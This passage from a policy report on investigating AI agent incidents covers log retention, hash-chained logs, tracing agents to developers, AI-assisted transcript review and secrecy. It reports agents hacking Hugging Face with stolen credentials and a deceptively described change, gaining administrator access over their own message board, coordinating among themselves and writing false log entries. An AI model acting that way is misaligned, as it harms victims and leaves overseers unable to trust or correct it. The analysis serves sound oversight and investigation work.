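Subpoenas and safe harbours help only if the evidence exists and somebody outside the developer can understand it. In August, the evidence was incomplete even though OpenAI cooperated, which gives some reason to doubt that outsiders could do this work. Most of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed had small gaps, none gave the time of each action, and three people could not have read them all without AI. A public body with stronger legal rights would have had the same problems.

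### What developers would have to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell and colleagues, recommended that companies keep three kinds of information for investigators: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. GovAI wants the rules to specify which data developers must preserve. Without a list, each developer decides what to keep, and may find out only after an incident what it should have kept.

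The table shows what a list might contain. A tool call is an agent's request to use a tool, such as a command to open a web page.

| Record | What to keep | What happened in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Each instruction, piece of reasoning, tool call and result, with its exact time | The investigators had to estimate the times |
| Network records | Each outside connection, and the run that made it | OpenAI took about a week after the attack to recognise its agents' part in it |
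| Model version | The weights, the code around the model, its tools, and which safeguards were on | OpenAI kept the main model but let nobody run it |
| Training records | The tasks and rewards at each stage | The investigators could not examine them |
| Safety decisions | Each alert, who reviewed it, what they decided and why | OpenAI has not explained why its staff let the test continue on 27 June |

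A record of safety decisions would be the easiest to keep, because a responder could write down the reason for dismissing an alert in a few minutes. But lawyers often discourage hacked companies from writing such things down, so developers might not keep this record unless a rule required it.

Storing the text is affordable. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, compared the August transcripts to 10,000 typical novels, which would fit on a memory stick. A developer's full archive is much larger. OpenAI searched the records of billions of runs to find the Medicare breach. If a billion runs averaged one megabyte each, storing them at $20 per terabyte per month would cost about $240,000 a year.

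Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a company blog post, puts OpenAI's default retention period for API customers at 30 days. Some customers have terms under which OpenAI keeps nothing. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the Medicare breach, so if a customer's agent had caused it, OpenAI could have deleted its copy of the records before noticing. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that rule does not cover a developer's internal tests. Six months would have been long enough for the known delays of 2026. A developer would also have to stop deleting relevant records as soon as it noticed an incident.

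Keeping records longer puts privacy at risk, because customers' agents handle medical files, legal papers and private messages. A rule could therefore require longer retention for internal tests, which contain much less of this material. Customers could also keep their own logs, because they often control the software that runs the agent, and every instruction and tool call passes through it.

### Keeping logs out of an agent's reach

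By 19 July, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored their main message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the records in any important way, but could not rule it out.

A safer design sends each log entry immediately to a separate system that accepts new entries but lets no one change old ones. The agent should have no credentials for that system. Storing logs separately matters more if developers follow the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which recommends single-use infrastructure where possible. Discarding a machine after each run makes it harder for agents to leave messages for one another, but it also destroys any log kept only on that machine. In August, some transcripts had gaps because the agents' computing environments had reset during the run.

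Developers can also make later changes to their logs detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character changes the fingerprint. If each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, nobody can alter or remove an old entry without breaking the chain. The developer could still rebuild the whole chain, so every day it would send a regulator the latest fingerprint, a string of 64 characters that reveals nothing about the log's contents. If the developer had to hand over the log a year later, investigators could recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with the regulator's copies to find out whether anyone had changed it.

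This method cannot show that an entry was true when the system recorded it. About 7% of the August transcripts contained small false entries that agents had made as tests, and a chain of fingerprints would have preserved those too. Investigators therefore need a second record from a system the agent does not control. Under the October guidance, developers should route any network access through a monitored gateway, which could supply that record. If the gateway shows an outside connection at 14:05 that is missing from the transcript, investigators can examine what the agent did at that time.

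A complete log can still be useless in practice. *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (Zorz, 2026) reports that CISA wants federal agencies to plan their logging around whether they can use the logs when an attack comes. AI developers could test their own logs by timing how long staff take to reconstruct a randomly chosen old run. This exercise would fit easily into the incident response drills that the October guidance already recommends.

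### Tracing an agent to its developer

Good records at the developer are no help to a victim who does not know which developer to ask. Suppose an agent breaks into a payroll company's server. An investigator could trace it in four steps:

1. The payroll company's log gives the intruder's IP address and the time.
2. A public registry shows who holds that address, which is often a cloud provider.
3. The cloud provider's records show which customer was using the address at that moment. The investigator will usually need a subpoena or court order to see them.
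4. If the customer is an AI developer, its network records show which run made the connection, and so which transcript to read.

The trail ends if any of these companies has deleted its log or recorded the time wrongly. It can also lead to the wrong organisation. In the Hugging Face attack, agents worked partly from a computing environment that another victim had rented from the cloud company Modal, so the third step would have led to that victim. The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on DseWiki had good evidence from IP addresses, but they too needed OpenAI to confirm it.

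Digital signatures could make tracing much faster. The developer signs each of its agent's requests with a secret key, and the website that receives the request checks the signature against a public key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the signature, whereas anyone can put "OpenAI" in a username. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests since 2025. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) describes a similar proposal for messages between agents.

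If Anthropic's test agents had signed their requests, and the State Department's website had checked for signatures, officials might have known in May who was sending unfinished visa applications. A signing rule would therefore have to cover internal tests as well as products. It would help less with escapes, because an agent that reaches the internet by an unexpected route may bypass the system that adds the signature, so an unsigned request could still have come from an agent.

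Authorised agents raise a separate problem, because if an employee lets an agent use her account, the company's log may record everything the agent does as her actions. The Technology Policy Institute notes that Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of an incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. Companies could record who delegated the task and which actions the agent took, but many systems record only the account.

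Tracing works worst for open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, because the developer has no transcript and the operator, whoever runs the model, can remove any identifier. An expert may recognise the model from its style, but this shows only who trained it, and thousands of people may have copies. The useful records belong to the operator. If the operator rents computers, the cloud provider may know the operator's identity, and in 2023 GovAI published a proposal for the US government to ensure that such providers check who their customers are. Somebody who runs a small model on a home computer would leave no such record. Police would have to find that person as they would any other hacker, and the person might have kept no logs.

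### Using AI to read the evidence

Three investigators each reading one novel every working day would need about 14 years to read the equivalent of 10,000 novels. Wijk and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and concluded that a similar investigation in six days would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a draft chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for transcripts with falsified entries missed several, including the one from the agent that had started the message board. The analysts also produced well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and did not highlight the most important findings.

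Some of the AI analysts' errors made the agents look better than they were. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made it look harmless. The first AI analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

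These errors were harder to judge because the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face also ran on. The investigators did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have. Most of the errors look like ordinary unreliability, which a model from a neutral company might also show. Still, an investigation that depends on a model under suspicion needs stronger checks than this one had time for.

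The simplest way to check AI analysts' work is to sample it. Suppose they label half a million short passages as harmless or suspicious. If people check 300 labels chosen at random and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. At about 2,000 words per passage, the sample would be as long as six novels, which a small team can manage. But an error rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 5,000 mislabelled passages, and one of them could contain the message that explains the attack. Investigators should therefore also work backwards from the harm and personally read the transcripts of the agents that caused it.

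Investigators can also test the AI analysts by planting passages whose meaning they already know. If the analysts find only 15 of 20 planted examples of deception, they are probably missing about a quarter of the real ones, provided the planted examples are equally hard to spot.

A second company's model would help most if it made different mistakes. If two models each missed 20% of the important passages, and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss only 4%. In practice the overlap would be larger, since the same plausible explanation might mislead both. A developer would object to sending its transcripts to a competitor. A public body could avoid this by running a downloadable model on its own computers, as Hugging Face did when it studied the attack. Such models are usually weaker than the best commercial ones, so they might work better for checking the main analysis than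 for doing it.

Independent computing would also keep a developer's safeguards from blocking investigators' requests. OpenAI had to remove safeguards that at first blocked some of the requests. A less cooperative developer could have left them on and blamed its security policy. OpenAI also supplied about $400,000 worth of computing, so a public body that ran ten investigations of this size a year would need around $4 million a year for computing.

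### Secret material and who decides what to publish

Transcripts can contain trade secrets, working attack code and private data, so developers have good reasons not to send copies to every agency that asks. Government systems can also be breached. In January 2024, hackers broke into a CISA system that held security information about US chemical plants, although CISA found no evidence that they took any of it.

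A secure reading room reduces the number of copies of the records. Courts use a similar arrangement in patent cases, where a company's source code stays on a computer without an internet connection and the other side's experts may print only a limited number of pages. For an AI incident, the room would also need enough computing power to run the models that read the transcripts.

The developer should not control the computers on which investigators examine its records. During the copyright case against OpenAI, lawyers for The New York Times searched training data on computers that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work. The lawyers did not think the erasure was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a change of settings that the publishers had requested. Whoever was right, the dispute could not have taken this form if the lawyers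 had kept their working files on their own machines.

The investigators would then have to decide what the public may read. In August OpenAI removed part of the name that one agent had given itself, saying it was intellectual property. OpenAI may have had a good reason, since the name could have revealed something about its methods, but nobody could have overruled the company if its reason was bad.

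An independent reviewer, such as a retired judge with technical advisers, could decide what to withhold from publication. The developer would mark each passage it wanted removed and explain what harm publishing it would do. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, proposes that secrecy be justified by a specific risk and open to later review. It would give details of an attack method only to people who have proper security and need the details to assess or fix the problem. The reviewer could release those details once the affected companies had repaired the flaw. Information about training might have to stay secret for longer, but the report could still describe what kind of information was missing and which conclusions depended on it.

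### Staff and their salaries

The October guidance encourages developers to work with independent outside auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies do not use established incident-response firms. Those firms know how to preserve evidence and trace an intruder, but most have little experience of how training shapes a model's behaviour. METR and Redwood have the opposite strengths, so a serious investigation would need both, as well as interviewers who can find out why a manager ignored a warning.

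Only some of these specialists command the salaries that AI developers pay, so a public body exempt from the federal pay cap (just under $200,000 for most specialists) would not need to pay everyone the same. It could employ ten AI researchers at $1 million each and 40 other staff at $250,000 each, for $20 million a year before overheads. Congress might find million-dollar public salaries hard to defend. The body could instead borrow researchers from universities and non-profits for each case, but it would have to check their ties to developers, and they might not be available when an incident happened.

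The UK AI Security Institute has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind despite paying much less than the industry. It can offer them early access to unreleased models and a chance to influence policy. An investigation board could offer similarly unusual work, though good staff might leave during long waits between serious cases.

### Could a government body do this work now?

Those who think it is too early can point to the government's own assessment. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists areas for future work that include monitoring, evidence collection and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. In their slides for the meeting, *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted the administration's 2025 plan to promote "mature federal capacity" for responding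 to AI incidents, which suggests that this capacity did not yet exist. In *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, Leiserson (2026) told two House subcommittees in December that Congress needed to strengthen the country's institutions for dealing with AI-enabled cyberattacks. A new agency that misread its first big case could damage an innocent company and discredit later investigations.

One reason to start now is that developers cannot read all this material either. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on AI to monitor their models during tests because there was so much data. A public body would use the same imperfect tools but would have months, rather than six days, to check the results. Governments also have experience with dangerous technical secrets. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) groups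 frontier AI with civil nuclear power, where US government inspectors already work permanently inside the plants.

An agency that delays can still hire better analysts later, but it cannot recover transcripts that developers have deleted in the meantime. Albergotti thinks that tools for keeping AI in check may need government-scale support, and a public investigator would give people a reason to build and test them.

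The two sides disagree less when the tasks are considered separately. A small public team could already order a developer to preserve its records, trace connections, establish a timeline and interview the people who handled the alerts. That would have answered most of the open questions about 27 June, and accident investigators and cybersecurity firms have had the necessary skills for years. Finding out how training produced a model's behaviour is much harder. A new body would probably need the developer's researchers to run some of the experiments, while its own specialists chose the tests and watched the results.
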